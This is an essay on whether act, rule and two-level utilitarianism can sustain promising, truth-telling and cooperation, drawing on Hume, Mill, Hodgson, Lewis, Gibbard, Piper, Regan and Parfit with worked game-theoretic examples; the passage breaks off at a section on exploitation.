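# Can Utilitarian Reasoning Preserve the Moral Practices That Sustain Cooperation?

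## The worry and the ideas needed to test it

A moral practice is a shared, socially enforced pattern of conduct on which people base their expectations. Promising, telling the truth, respecting property and returning favours are all moral practices. They let people cooperate over long periods, often with strangers. For example, a builder buys materials before the customer pays, and a patient acts on what her doctor tells her.

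Utilitarianism is the view that what matters morally is the total welfare of everyone affected, with each person's welfare counting equally. Critics have long suspected that utilitarian reasoning undermines the moral practices that sustain cooperation, even though cooperation greatly increases welfare. Their concern is that people who settle each question by asking what would produce the most welfare will keep finding exceptions to a practice until nobody can rely on it. A similar doubt applies to governments that rank policies by measured welfare and to AI systems with a welfare goal.

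### The argument

The worry can be set out in four steps.

1. Long-term cooperation rests on moral practices such as promising, truth-telling and property.
2. These practices work only if people follow them even when breaking them looks better.
3. Someone who decides by maximising welfare breaks a practice whenever breaking it looks better.
4. So a society of people who all decide in this way will lose the practices, and much of its cooperation with them.

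If the argument is sound, it counts against utilitarianism by utilitarians' own standard, because losing cooperation reduces welfare. The closest modern statement of the argument comes from Hooker (2020), a philosopher with utilitarian sympathies. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, he asks what would happen if everyone knew that everyone else decided by expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An act with a 40% chance of +5 and a 60% chance of −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

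People are bad at calculating which act would have the best consequences, and they favour their own interests when they try. Nearly everyone knows this about everyone else, so they would expect others to steal, lie or break their word whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best. Hooker concludes that people would then spend heavily on protecting themselves and be very reluctant to trust what others say or to cooperate over time.

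*Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) collects several related objections from critics. They argue that constant calculation would be slow, and that uncertainty about consequences would leave room for selfishness. Plans would fail because each person would expect the others to reconsider at every moment what would maximise welfare. Honesty and fidelity would weaken, since both require acting on principles other than "produce the most welfare".

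Both philosophers are predicting from ordinary knowledge of human nature, and neither can cite an observed society of welfare calculators. Their predictions also depend in large part on bias and error, which a better calculator might have less of.

Premises 2 and 3 are also less secure than they look. Promising has survived a great many broken promises, so premise 2 can only mean that people must keep their word on *most* of the occasions when breaking it looks attractive. In premise 3, whether a breach "looks better" depends on which effects the maximiser counts. She will break her word often if she counts only the effects on the people in front of her, and less often if she also counts the damage to other people's trust. How much less often depends on how much damage a single breach, which may be secret, actually does.

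### Act, rule and two-level utilitarianism

Suppose Maya has promised to help her neighbour Tom move house on Saturday. That morning, a food bank calls her because it is short of volunteers. She works out that she would do slightly more good there, even after counting Tom's disappointment, his inability to load the van alone, and any harm her example does to the general habit of keeping promises.

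Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative would produce more total welfare. If Maya's sums are correct, she ought to go to the food bank, however small the margin. The philosopher W. D. Ross based a famous objection on this in 1930. He imagined a case in which keeping a promise would bring 1,000 units of good to one person, while breaking it would bring 1,001 units to somebody else. He thought most people would want a far larger gap before they excused breaking the promise.

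Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, sets out the utilitarian replies. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held that mutual reliance matters so much that in ordinary cases scarcely any advantage could outweigh the harm of breaking a definite promise. Peter Singer, a present-day utilitarian, accepts exceptions more readily. He holds that people need only a habit of keeping promises unless doing so would clearly cause more harm than good. If Sidgwick is right, cases like Maya's are rare, but the utilitarian verdict is the same when one occurs.

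Rule utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare. Maya must now ask which rule about promises it would be best for people in general to accept. A rule allowing breaches for any small gain would leave promises worth little. A rule with an exception for disasters would do better, and Hooker includes such an exception in the code he favours. A slightly understaffed food bank is not a disaster, so helping Tom is the right act.

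Two-level utilitarianism, which R. M. Hare developed most fully, is the view that people should live by firm rules day to day and use welfare calculation to choose the rules and settle rare conflicts. On this view too, Maya should go to Tom's house, and she will probably go without calculating. But most two-level utilitarians keep the act-utilitarian account of what makes an act right. On that account, if the food bank would have done more good, Maya acted wrongly even though she followed the best method for deciding.

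That odd-sounding result depends on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when deciding. A decision procedure is the method a person or system actually uses to decide. The two can differ without contradiction. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, borrows the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's comparison with golfers, who play good shots without first working out the physics that determines where the ball lands.

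| View | What makes Maya's act right | How Maya should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism as a decision procedure | It produces the most welfare | Estimate the welfare from each option |
| Two-level utilitarianism | It produces the most welfare | Keep the promise, except in rare conflicts |
| Rule utilitarianism | The best generally accepted rules permit it | Follow those rules |

The argument from premises 1 to 4 targets the view in the top row, which has never had a known defender, according to the textbook. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, did not expect people to calculate before every moral judgment, and Sidgwick thought that motives other than universal benevolence might serve the general happiness better. Hooker reports that nearly all consequentialists (the wider group of thinkers who judge by outcomes) agree that everyday decisions should follow rules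 against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking.

Utilitarians have therefore largely conceded the argument as a warning about method, but they have not conceded that people who believe only welfare matters will be unable to follow rules steadily. Hooker points out that an act utilitarian recommends to each person whatever procedure would do the most good if that person used it, so Maya's best procedure may differ from Tom's. A rule utilitarian recommends one code for everybody. This difference matters for a practice like promising, which is valuable because it lets people know what to expect of one another.

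### Cooperation as a game

Much of the evidence on the worry comes from simple games that economists and psychologists use to study cooperation. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each person gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect (refuse to cooperate). In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

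| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row player cares only about her own payoff. If the column player cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives her a higher payoff either way, and the same is true for the column player, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, which means that no player has reason to change their choice if the others keep theirs.

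Now suppose the numbers stand for welfare and both players care about the total. Cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. A utilitarian therefore cooperates whatever the other does, and the dilemma disappears. So experiments in which selfish calculation ruins cooperation are, on their own, weak evidence about people who calculate everyone's welfare.

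The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Players can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. Say four players hold 10 units each and the experimenter doubles the pot. For each unit a player pays in, she gets back only half a unit, but the group gets 2. Each player ends with 20 units if all four pay in everything, and with 10 if nobody pays. If one player pays nothing while the others pay in everything, she ends with 25 and they end with 15. Here too, a selfish player keeps her money, while a utilitarian pays in.

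In the trust game, the two kinds of calculation differ less clearly. One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender sends 10 and it is tripled, the receiver has 30. A selfish receiver keeps it all, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing.

The two players have 30 between them however the receiver divides it. If they are equally well off and an extra pound means more to whoever has less, a utilitarian receiver should return 15, and the sender gains by trusting her. But she returns the money because he needs it, not because he trusted her. If she knows of someone much poorer than either of them, giving that person all 30 may produce more total welfare, and the sender then loses his stake. A promise is more like this game than like the prisoner's dilemma, because one party has already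 relied on the other by the time the other has to choose.

### Hume's conventions and Mill's almanac

The idea that moral practices are useful human inventions is older than the word "utilitarian". The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued around 1740 that justice and promise-keeping arise from convention. People favor themselves and their friends, and goods are scarce and easy to take. Everyone therefore benefits from a rule that people keep what they have, provided that others follow it too. Such a rule can arise without a formal agreement. Hume compared the process to two men who row in time without having promised to, and to the slow growth of languages and money.

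Promises solve a further problem. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever helps first cannot be sure the other will help in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Saying "I promise" gives a person a reason to return the help, because if he breaks his word he can expect nobody to trust him again.

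The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table show when that penalty is enough. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with probability *p* of another round after each one, and a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating yields at least as much when *p* is one half or more. Even selfish people can sustain the practice if they meet often enough and notice breaches.

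Hume saw that the benefit comes from the whole scheme, not from each act within it. Returning a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot" may leave the public worse off, but he thought the scheme's good effects could not be separated from its bad ones. He also thought people could not assign property case by case to whoever would use it best, because they would never agree on who that was, and their quarrels would destroy the peace the rule was meant to secure. This argument is close to premise 2.

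But he also claimed that if people cared about everyone as they care about themselves, they would never have invented property, much as close families hold things in common. On that view, a society of sincere utilitarians might lose some of these practices because it no longer needed them. The claim is more convincing for property than for promising, because even generous people need to know who will turn up on a given day.

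Bentham took the term "utility" from Hume (Scarre, 1996, *Utilitarianism*) and made the promotion of happiness the test of both laws and actions. Edmund Burke was among those who objected to such testing. In 1790 he defended inherited institutions as a store of experience larger than any one person's reason.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic utilitarian answer in *What Utilitarianism Is* (1861). Critics had complained that nobody has time to calculate an act's effects on general happiness before acting. Mill replied that people had learned over the whole past of the human species which kinds of act tend to help and which tend to harm, and that the rules of ordinary morality record what they learned. He called these rules secondary principles and compared them to the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables that saves sailors from calculating the positions of the stars at sea. He thought people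 should appeal directly to the principle of utility only when secondary principles conflict.

Mill applied this to lying. A lie may get someone past an awkward moment, but every departure from truth makes what people say less trustworthy, and he thought nearly all social well-being depends on that trustworthiness. A lie for a small convenience is therefore not truly useful. He allowed exceptions, such as withholding facts from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, but wanted people to recognise them openly and define their limits so that they would not spread.

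This answers the complaint about time, but it does less against the complaint about exceptions. Critics charged that a utilitarian under temptation will see more use in breaking a rule than in keeping it, and Mill replied that people who want excuses can find them in any moral creed. That is true, but they may find more of them in a creed that requires every rule, in principle, to be justified by its effect on welfare. Mill's case against lying also assumes that each lie does real damage to general trust, which is hard to believe of a lie that nobody discovers. Hume had noticed the same problem with secret loans, which a borrower still owes even though the public will never learn whether he repaid them.

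### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Disputes about utilitarianism and moral practices often go wrong because one side is asking whether utilitarianism approves of a practice and the other is asking whether it approves of each act within that practice. Utilitarianism plainly approves of promising, since a world with promises is better than one without them, but it doesn't automatically follow that it approves of keeping each promise. Liberman argues this against act utilitarians who appeal to the value of the convention. On his view, the convention explains why people can form expectations at all, but only the consequences of keeping a particular promise can give an act utilitarian a reason to keep it.

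A separate question is whether the practice survives when people use utilitarianism as their decision procedure. This is an empirical question about cause and effect. The answer may depend on how well people estimate consequences, what they know about one another's methods, whether breaches are discovered, and how many others are also calculating consequences. A practice could be fully justified on utilitarian grounds and still collapse among people who reason as utilitarians. If it survives, the reason might be unrelated to their theory, such as habit or fear of a bad reputation.

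We also need to know whether a practice deserves to be kept. Loyalty among corrupt police officers is a moral practice in the sense used here, because officers share it, enforce it socially, and plan around it, and it helps them cooperate for years. If welfare calculation led some of them to testify, the practice would erode and nearly everyone else would gain. Mill insisted that the received moral code has no divine right and that people still have much to learn about the effects of their actions. Evidence that calculation weakens a practice counts against calculation only if the practice did more good than whatever would replace it, or if, as Ross believed of promises, it binds people for reasons that go beyond welfare.

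## Promises and truth-telling when everyone is known to calculate

Hooker's forecast about a society of calculators depended on bias and error, so people who calculated well might still trust one another. D. H. Hodgson, an Australian lawyer and philosopher, argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that they would not. He imagined a society in which everyone applies act utilitarianism without mistakes, and this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Hodgson claimed that such people could not make useful promises or give one another reason to believe what they said.

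### Why a promise might carry no information

Suppose Maya and Tom live in this society. Tom is thinking of hiring a van for Saturday, which is worth doing only if Maya helps him load it. She says, "I promise to come." She cannot count keeping her word as good in itself. Cholbi (2013) explains in *A plethora of promises* that, on the most plausible utilitarian account, a promise is valuable because of the assurance it gives. Tom can plan around Maya's coming, and he is worse off if she doesn't. So the promise gives Maya a new reason to come only if it changes what Tom expects.

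MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* lays out Hodgson's reasoning in numbered steps. Adapted to Maya and Tom, it goes like this:

1. Maya will come only if coming produces the most welfare.
2. Her promise makes coming more valuable only if Tom now expects her more than he did before.
3. Tom has grounds to expect her more only if the promise has made coming more valuable.
4. Each of them knows that the other reasons in this way.
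5. So Maya cannot tell whether coming is best until she knows what Tom expects, and Tom cannot tell what to expect until he knows whether coming is best.

Suppose that if Tom hires the van, total welfare is 10 if Maya comes and 2 if she goes to the food bank. If he doesn't hire it, total welfare is 3 if she comes and 6 if she goes to the food bank. Maya should come if Tom has hired the van and go to the food bank if he hasn't, while Tom should hire it only if she is coming. These numbers don't determine which pair of choices they will make, and Hodgson argues that saying "I promise" doesn't either.

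*Utilitarianism, egoism and promises* (Pruss, 2022) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who go into separate booths and each raise a hand. If they raise the same hand, both get something good. Beforehand, they promise each other to raise the right hand. Because they always share the same outcome, neither is tempted to cheat, and it makes no difference whether they are perfect utilitarians or perfect egoists. In either case, the promise seems to give them no reason to choose right over left. Hodgson's argument therefore applies to people who care about everyone's welfare, unlike most arguments drawn from the prisoner's dilemma.

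A similar argument applies to truth-telling. In Pruss's *Utilitarianism and communication* (2022), Bob reaches a fork in the road. Alice, who knows which path has a man-eating lion on it, points left and roars. If she had the ordinary habit of using such signs truthfully, her sign would be evidence of where the lion is. But Bob knows that she has no such habit. She will use the sign truthfully only if she expects him to take it as a warning, and he should take it as a warning only if he expects her to use it truthfully. Pruss concludes that they can communicate only if at least one of them follows convention for some reason other than utility, though he says he is far from confident in the argument.

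If Hodgson is right, act utilitarianism would be a disastrous decision procedure for a whole society, even if everyone applied it perfectly. It could still be the correct criterion of rightness.

### Replies by Singer, Lewis and Gibbard

In "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?" (1972), Peter Singer replied that Hodgson had found no reason for his utilitarians to tell the truth but had given them no reason to lie either, so even a slight reason to tell the truth might be enough to decide the matter. A hearer who worked out that the speaker had such a reason would begin to expect the truth, which would give the speaker a stronger reason to tell it.

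One possible reason Singer gives for telling the truth is that there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. Suppose Tom asks which of five buses goes to the hospital, and there is an even chance that he will believe Maya's answer. If she names the right bus, he catches it half the time. If she names a wrong one, he catches the right bus only if he disbelieves her and then picks correctly from the other four. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/4, or one in eight, so she should tell the truth.

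The advantage disappears when a question has only two answers, such as whether there is a late train on Monday, because anyone who disbelieves the false answer will believe the true one. Singer thought people could reword such questions to allow more answers. MIT OpenCourseWare doubts that this helps, because adding options about whether the moon is made of cheese produces more false answers but not more ways of missing the train. Singer's calculation also depends on the even chance of being believed, so it requires hearers who already have some tendency to take words at face value. If Tom treats Maya's words as noise, he finds the right bus one time in five whatever she says, and she has no reason to prefer the truth.

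He also argued that utilitarians would keep promises and tell the truth to support these useful practices. Hodgson answered that people who formed a habit of keeping promises, even when breaking one would do more good, would have partly given up act utilitarianism. They might gain a great deal from the habit, but they would no longer be the people in his example. Without the habit, their reason to support the practice is often weak, because one broken promise does little to damage it.

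Singer defended promises by treating them as a kind of truth-telling. For him, when Maya promises Tom that she will come, she is saying roughly that she thinks coming will be best, counting the harm of letting him down, and that she predicts she will come. If Tom can believe what people tell him at all, he can believe this. But Maya may revise her prediction, so Tom could plan around it less confidently than around an ordinary promise.

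The American philosopher David Lewis gave a simpler reply in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972). He imagined two rational act utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. They get the best result only if both press the same colour. If one sends the message "I pressed red", and the other expects truthfulness whenever true beliefs would do the most good, the hearer presses red too. The speaker therefore does best by telling the truth, and neither has departed from act utilitarianism.

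According to Lewis's abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson's mistake was to assume that his utilitarians had only the premises he stated in the example. They could also know that people around them tend to be truthful. Once that convention exists, each utilitarian has a reason to follow it, because doing so leads others to believe what is true. This doesn't show that truthfulness must prevail. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2013) found several equilibria in the sender-and-receiver game that Lewis devised, and the receiver does not always act correctly.

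Allan Gibbard defended a similar view in his 1971 Harvard dissertation, which Piper describes in detail in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (1978). In the example, two act utilitarians have agreed to play tennis, and each will go to the courts only if the other seems likely enough to be there. Gibbard answers that they can consult their society's record of keeping such agreements. If people there have usually kept them, each player has grounds to expect the other to come, and going becomes the best thing to do.

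The record need not be very good. Suppose a game adds 6 units to total welfare, and a wasted trip by either player subtracts 2. Let *p* be the probability that the other player turns up. Going has an expected value of 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 2. Staying at home has an expected value of −2*p*, because the other player may make a wasted trip. Going is better whenever *p* is above one in five.

Gibbard also considered a society with no record because everyone has just converted to act utilitarianism. He suggested that people there would sometimes do the most good by keeping an agreement in order to teach others to expect it. A few wasted trips would be a small loss compared with the benefit of being able to make agreements from then on.

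### Piper's rejoinder

Hodgson asked how promising could exist at all among people who are known to be act utilitarians. Adrian Piper, an American philosopher and artist, thinks the replies by Gibbard, Lewis and Singer all assume what they need to prove. Gibbard supposes a history of kept agreements, and Lewis supposes truthfulness. Singer's everyday examples, such as telling someone the time, seem convincing because we already rely on one another to tell the truth. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper says a refutation would have to show that utilitarian reasoning could establish promising and truth-telling without help from expectations that came from somewhere else.

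Piper's most interesting argument is against the teaching effect. Suppose Maya happens to keep the first promise anyone has made. Tom had no reason to expect her, so he did not hire the van, and her arrival satisfied no expectation. She may have done some good, but no more than if she had turned up unannounced. An onlooker could learn that helping a neighbour is useful. In Piper's view, though, the onlooker would learn nothing about the value of keeping a promise, and so would have no reason to expect the next one to be kept.

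She also argues that the tennis players have more than two options. With no basis for predicting each other, they might go to the courts or stay at home, but they might equally walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand. Even if both happened to turn up at the courts, they would not recognise this as the solution to a shared problem.

This last point is overstated, because many acts are better or worse regardless of what anyone expects. Each player can rule out breaking windows for that reason. An agreement also picks out one option, which is most useful when there are many.

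The argument against the teaching effect is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the assumption that onlookers learn only what they can infer from act-utilitarian theory. People usually learn from conduct more directly. If Tom sees Maya keep her promises five times, he will probably expect her to do so the sixth time, even if he can't explain why she does it. His expectation gives her a utilitarian reason to keep her promise.

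Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, found the same hidden assumption in Hodgson's parallel argument about punishment. Rex is a dictator whom everyone knows to be an act utilitarian, and he punishes only to deter later crimes. Suppose there will be ten opportunities for crime. Punishing the tenth crime would deter nobody, so Rex won't do it. Everyone knows this, so punishing the ninth cannot make anyone fear punishment for the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier crime. Hodgson had a separate argument for an endless series of opportunities.

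Regan points out that both arguments work only if seeing Rex punish someone never changes what people expect him to do next. If expectations were that rigid, punishment would cause suffering for no benefit, and Rex would be right to avoid it. If they can change, Hodgson has not shown that Rex cannot deter anyone. Regan does not prove that act utilitarians can shape expectations by their behaviour. He says only that people in general can, and that he has seen no good reason to think utilitarians are an exception. He concludes that promising and truth-telling are possible in a society of act utilitarians, but that act utilitarianism does not guarantee them.

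### Impossible or only fragile?

Piper's test shows that among act utilitarians, knowing that everyone wants the most welfare is not enough to predict whether a promise will be kept. People who give promises some independent weight don't have this problem. If Maya thinks she ought to come because she promised, and Tom knows this, he can hire the van without first working out what she expects him to expect.

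It doesn't follow that the practices could never arise among act utilitarians. To show that, Hodgson would have to assume people with no habits or memories of promising, and no real society is like that. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* credits the philosopher John Rawls with the reply that utilitarians would remember rules of thumb from the society they came from. Piper asks how they would publicly adopt those rules. An explicit agreement to do so would itself need support, but they may not need to agree on anything. If everyone remembers that people used to keep their promises and expects some of this to continue, they have the kind of record Gibbard described.

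Hodgson's argument also requires common knowledge that everyone is a perfect act utilitarian. Suppose Tom thinks there is a fair chance that Maya is an ordinary person who keeps promises out of habit. He may then hire the van, and if Maya knows this, she has a reason to come even though he is wrong about her. In the tennis example, a one-in-four chance that the other player acts out of habit would be enough.

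The remaining assumption is the narrow one that rational players may use only the payoffs and what follows from them. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people who need to coordinate without talking often succeed by choosing whatever stands out. He thought this was rational, since people using a theory that excludes such clues do worse than people using ordinary instinct. In Pruss's game, the promise makes the right hand stand out. Two players who follow the promise will match every time, while two who choose at random will match half the time.

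Pruss argues against relying on the promise. Suppose Alice and Bob promised to raise their right hands, but each had a very weak reason *not* to keep the promise, and both knew it. They would then raise their left hands, and it would be odd for them to switch suddenly to the right if that reason shrank to nothing. But the argument also works in reverse. If they had a very weak reason to *keep* the promise, they would raise their right hands, and shrinking that reason to nothing should not make them switch to the left. The argument therefore leaves the original case unsettled, and it suggests that even a tiny known leaning towards keeping one's word could be enough for them to keep the promise.

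Philosophers disagree about whether act utilitarians could solve the problem without any such leaning. Gauthier (1975), in *Coordination*, proposed adding a principle to act utilitarianism: when one equilibrium is better than all the others, each person should do their part in it. For Maya and Tom, that means hiring the van and coming to load it. Gauthier thought the principle was in the spirit of act utilitarianism, since it applies only where the original theory gives no definite answer. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, sides with Hodgson, arguing that the principle answers "What should we do?", but an act utilitarian asks "What should I do, given what the others will do?" If Maya has no reason to think Tom will follow the principle, she has no act-utilitarian reason to follow it herself. Sugden seems right, but even a little experience of other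 people could give Maya a reason to think Tom will follow it.

The claim that these practices would survive but be fragile is more plausible, and it needs much weaker assumptions. It can be true even if people have a long history of keeping promises and are as fallible as real people. It requires only a widespread suspicion that others will break a promise whenever that looks better. Common knowledge that people do this would make the problem worse.

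The tennis example shows how such a practice could fail. While each player thinks the other has more than a one-in-five chance of turning up, both should go, and an occasional breach does no lasting harm. If breaches push that estimate below one in five, both should stay at home, and every missed game confirms their low expectations. People who want to restore the practice must then turn up for a while even though staying at home has the higher expected utility, as Gibbard's teachers would. The threshold also depends on how bad a wasted trip is. If it subtracted 20 units instead of 2, each player should go only if they thought the other had at least a 43% chance of coming.

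Reliance partly protects the practice of promising. Once Tom has hired the van, letting him down does more harm, so fewer alternatives would justify it. Among utilitarians who already expected one another to keep promises, the promises most likely to be broken would be those that nobody had yet relied on much and those whose breach nobody would discover. The practice would be weaker than ours, but people could still use it to make plans.

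Pruss suspects that real utilitarians get by only by free-riding on people who treat promises as binding. That is partly fair, since people would trust a utilitarian's promises less if nobody else had made promising reliable. But a utilitarian who keeps her word because others are counting on it also adds to the record of kept promises that everyone relies on.

Hodgson also applied his argument to a lone act utilitarian, who may have more trouble getting others to believe him. Sumner (1969), in a review also titled *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, describes such a person, Smith, whose rational and tolerant neighbours all know how he decides. Hodgson claims that Smith will sometimes fail to do the most good because he accepts act utilitarianism and applies it correctly. Regan thought that coordination between utilitarians was the easiest of Hodgson's problems, because they share a goal. Smith's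 neighbours do not share his, and he has to convince them that he will keep his word even when he could do more good by breaking it.

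## How well-meaning maximisers can fail together

In the prisoner's dilemma, utilitarians need only a shared goal to cooperate. Each raises the total payoff by cooperating, whatever the other does, so they get 3 each without making promises or knowing anything about each other.

Regan proves that no group of utilitarians, however large, can face a true prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each person has one act that is best for the total whatever the others do, yet some other pattern of behaviour would produce a higher total than everyone doing their best act. If we start from that other pattern and switch people to their best acts one at a time, no switch can lower the total. The final total is therefore at least as high as the first, which contradicts the supposition. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, the switches take the total from 2 to 5 to 6.

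Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, reaches the same result by comparing the aims that different theories give people. He calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that a group will achieve the aims it gives each member less well if everyone successfully follows it than if nobody does. Self-interest and a morality on which parents should put their own children first can both be self-defeating in this way, because they give different people different aims. If two parents who follow this morality can each give either a small benefit to their own child or a larger one to the other's, both will choose the small benefit, and both children will end up with less.

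Utilitarianism gives everyone the same aim. If a group brings about the best outcome it can, no member could have done more good by acting differently, so every member has acted as utilitarianism requires.

This also answers the familiar argument that utilitarians will kill a lawn by cutting across it, since each person who does so saves time and alone does no visible harm. Critics who argue this wrongly assume that an act which is right when nobody else does it is still right when everybody does. In Regan's example, Charlotte and Emily can each cross a lawn that is worth 10 units untouched. Each crossing brings a benefit of 4 units, but the first does 3 units of damage and the second destroys the remaining 7. The total is 10 if nobody crosses, 11 if one of them does, and 8 if both do. Once Charlotte has crossed, Emily does more good by walking round.

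But on a real lawn, once enough people have worn the grass away, one more person crossing does no further damage. If everyone else is already crossing, she does the most good by crossing too, because it saves her a minute. A group of utilitarians could therefore preserve the lawn or ruin it, and in either case each of them could be acting rightly.

### Regan's two buttons

In Regan's clearest example of this problem, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers below are total welfare.

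| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If Whiff and Poof both push, they produce 10, and neither could have done better alone, because holding back would have cut the total to 0. If neither pushes, they produce 6, and again neither could have done better alone, because a lone push would have cut the total to 0. Both therefore satisfy act utilitarianism whether they produce 10 or 6. Regan calls the theory indeterminate in such cases.

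If Whiff doesn't know what Poof will do, his best choice depends on the probability *p* he assigns to Poof pushing. Pushing has an expected value of 10*p*, and holding back has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*), so pushing is better only if *p* is above 0.375. If each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other will push, both hold back and get 6 instead of 10, even though neither has been selfish or miscalculated.

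Parfit found the same gap in a table with three options for each person. He thought it a milder fault than self-defeat, because in these cases utilitarianism only fails to direct people towards the best outcome and doesn't direct them away from it. Whiff could not have improved on 6 by acting alone, but the two of them could have reached 10 by acting together.

The loss can be greater in a large group. Regan imagines 100 people who can each do 1 unit of good alone or join a project that yields 110 units if at least 60 take part. If exactly 60 join, the total is 150, because the other 40 still do 1 unit each. But if nobody has joined, one person who joins achieves nothing and gives up her 1 unit, so everybody should keep working alone, for a total of 100.

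Even the escape from the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Suppose a cooperator who meets a defector gets −4 instead of 0. Selfish players still face a prisoner's dilemma, but the combined payoffs are now 6 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does. This has the same structure as the two buttons. A utilitarian should now defect against someone she knows will defect, and she should cooperate with a stranger only if she thinks he is more than one-sixth likely to cooperate.

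Several philosophers have tried to show that act utilitarianism requires Whiff and Poof to push after all. One argument, from symmetry, is that their positions are identical, so whatever is right for one is right for the other, and the best thing they can both do is push. Regan replies by changing the totals to 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best outcome now requires them to act differently, but the symmetry argument leads both to push and get 3. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that people in this position should choose at random. Their best option is then for each to push with probability 0.8, which gives an expected total of 3.2.

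Whiff could instead treat Poof's choice as a coin toss. In the original case, pushing would then have an expected value of 5 and holding back 3, so if Poof did the same, both would push and, by luck, get the best result. If a push by Whiff alone produced 5 instead of 0, the same reasoning would lead Whiff to push and Poof to hold back, and they would get 5, less than if neither had pushed.

Peter Singer and others proposed dividing the credit for a joint result equally among everyone who took part. Suppose a project yields 110 units of good, and the 99 people who have joined are enough to secure all of it. A hundredth person would get credit for 1.1 units, so she would join, even though she would add nothing and could do 1 unit of good elsewhere. Now suppose a project yields 50 units but needs 60 people, and 59 have joined. The sixtieth would get credit for only 50/60 of a unit, so she would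 do 1 unit of good elsewhere and the group would lose all 50.

### Co-operative utilitarianism

One possible remedy is a rule that everyone should do their part in the best pattern for the whole group, whatever the others do. If everyone obeyed it, they would get the best possible result. But Whiff would have to push even if Poof was certain not to, and the total would then be 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed.

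Regan wanted a theory whose followers would always produce the best result they could as a group, however few they were, given how everyone else behaved. He proved that no theory can guarantee this if all it requires of people is particular acts, such as pushing or holding back. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, also requires people to have certain attitudes and beliefs about one another. Each person should go through five steps:

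1. Be ready to join with others in producing the best results possible.
2. Identify who else is willing to join and understands the situation, including who the other willing people are.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving, or how they would respond.
4. Identify the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour.
5. Do your own part in the plan.

If Whiff and Poof both carry out these steps correctly, each recognises that the other is willing, and both push. If Poof is selfish and holds back, Whiff is a group of one, and his best plan is to hold back too. Regan compares this with a lifeboat that needs two people to launch it, where a lone volunteer has done his part by being ready, even though he can only wait.

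Regan holds that people can produce the best result without cooperating. Suppose Poof pushes only because he wrongly believes that pushing will benefit him personally. The total is 10 if Whiff pushes too, but Poof is not trying to achieve anything with Whiff. Cooperation can also fail between two people of goodwill if Poof thinks that Whiff is selfish, or thinks that Whiff believes Poof is selfish. These beliefs about beliefs could go on without end. Regan answers that people need only a few correct beliefs about one another's motives and understanding, provided they hold no false beliefs at higher levels.

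Anyone who carries out all five steps correctly also does what act utilitarianism requires, so an act utilitarian can accept the theory without giving up her own. But it is hard to identify who is willing to cooperate. If Whiff mistakes a selfish person for a willing one, he pushes alone and gets 0. Without evidence that raises his estimate of the chance that the other person will push above 0.375, he is no better off than before. Regan also admits that his test of a theory leaves out the side effects of following the required steps, such as the time they take.

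Moral practices can give people evidence about what others will do. Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, argues that the principle of utility alone gives a person no definite duty when the value of her contribution depends on what many others do. He thinks institutions can give her one, because they are equilibria in which people already have settled roles. If everyone in a village clears the ditch beside their own house, a newcomer can see that her part is to clear the ditch beside hers. People can then use the principle of utility to judge which institutions are better. If Bailey is right, utilitarians have a strong reason to maintain shared practices, since without such practices they may not know how to do the most good.

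### Exploitation and the threat to punish

A utilitarian may do the best she can, given how others behave, and still be easy to exploit. Suppose Maya, a utilitarian, repeatedly plays the original prisoner's dilemma with Rob, who is selfish. If he defects and she cooperates, he gets 5 and she gets 0, but their total is still 3 higher than if she defected too. So she should keep cooperating unless defecting would change his later behaviour.

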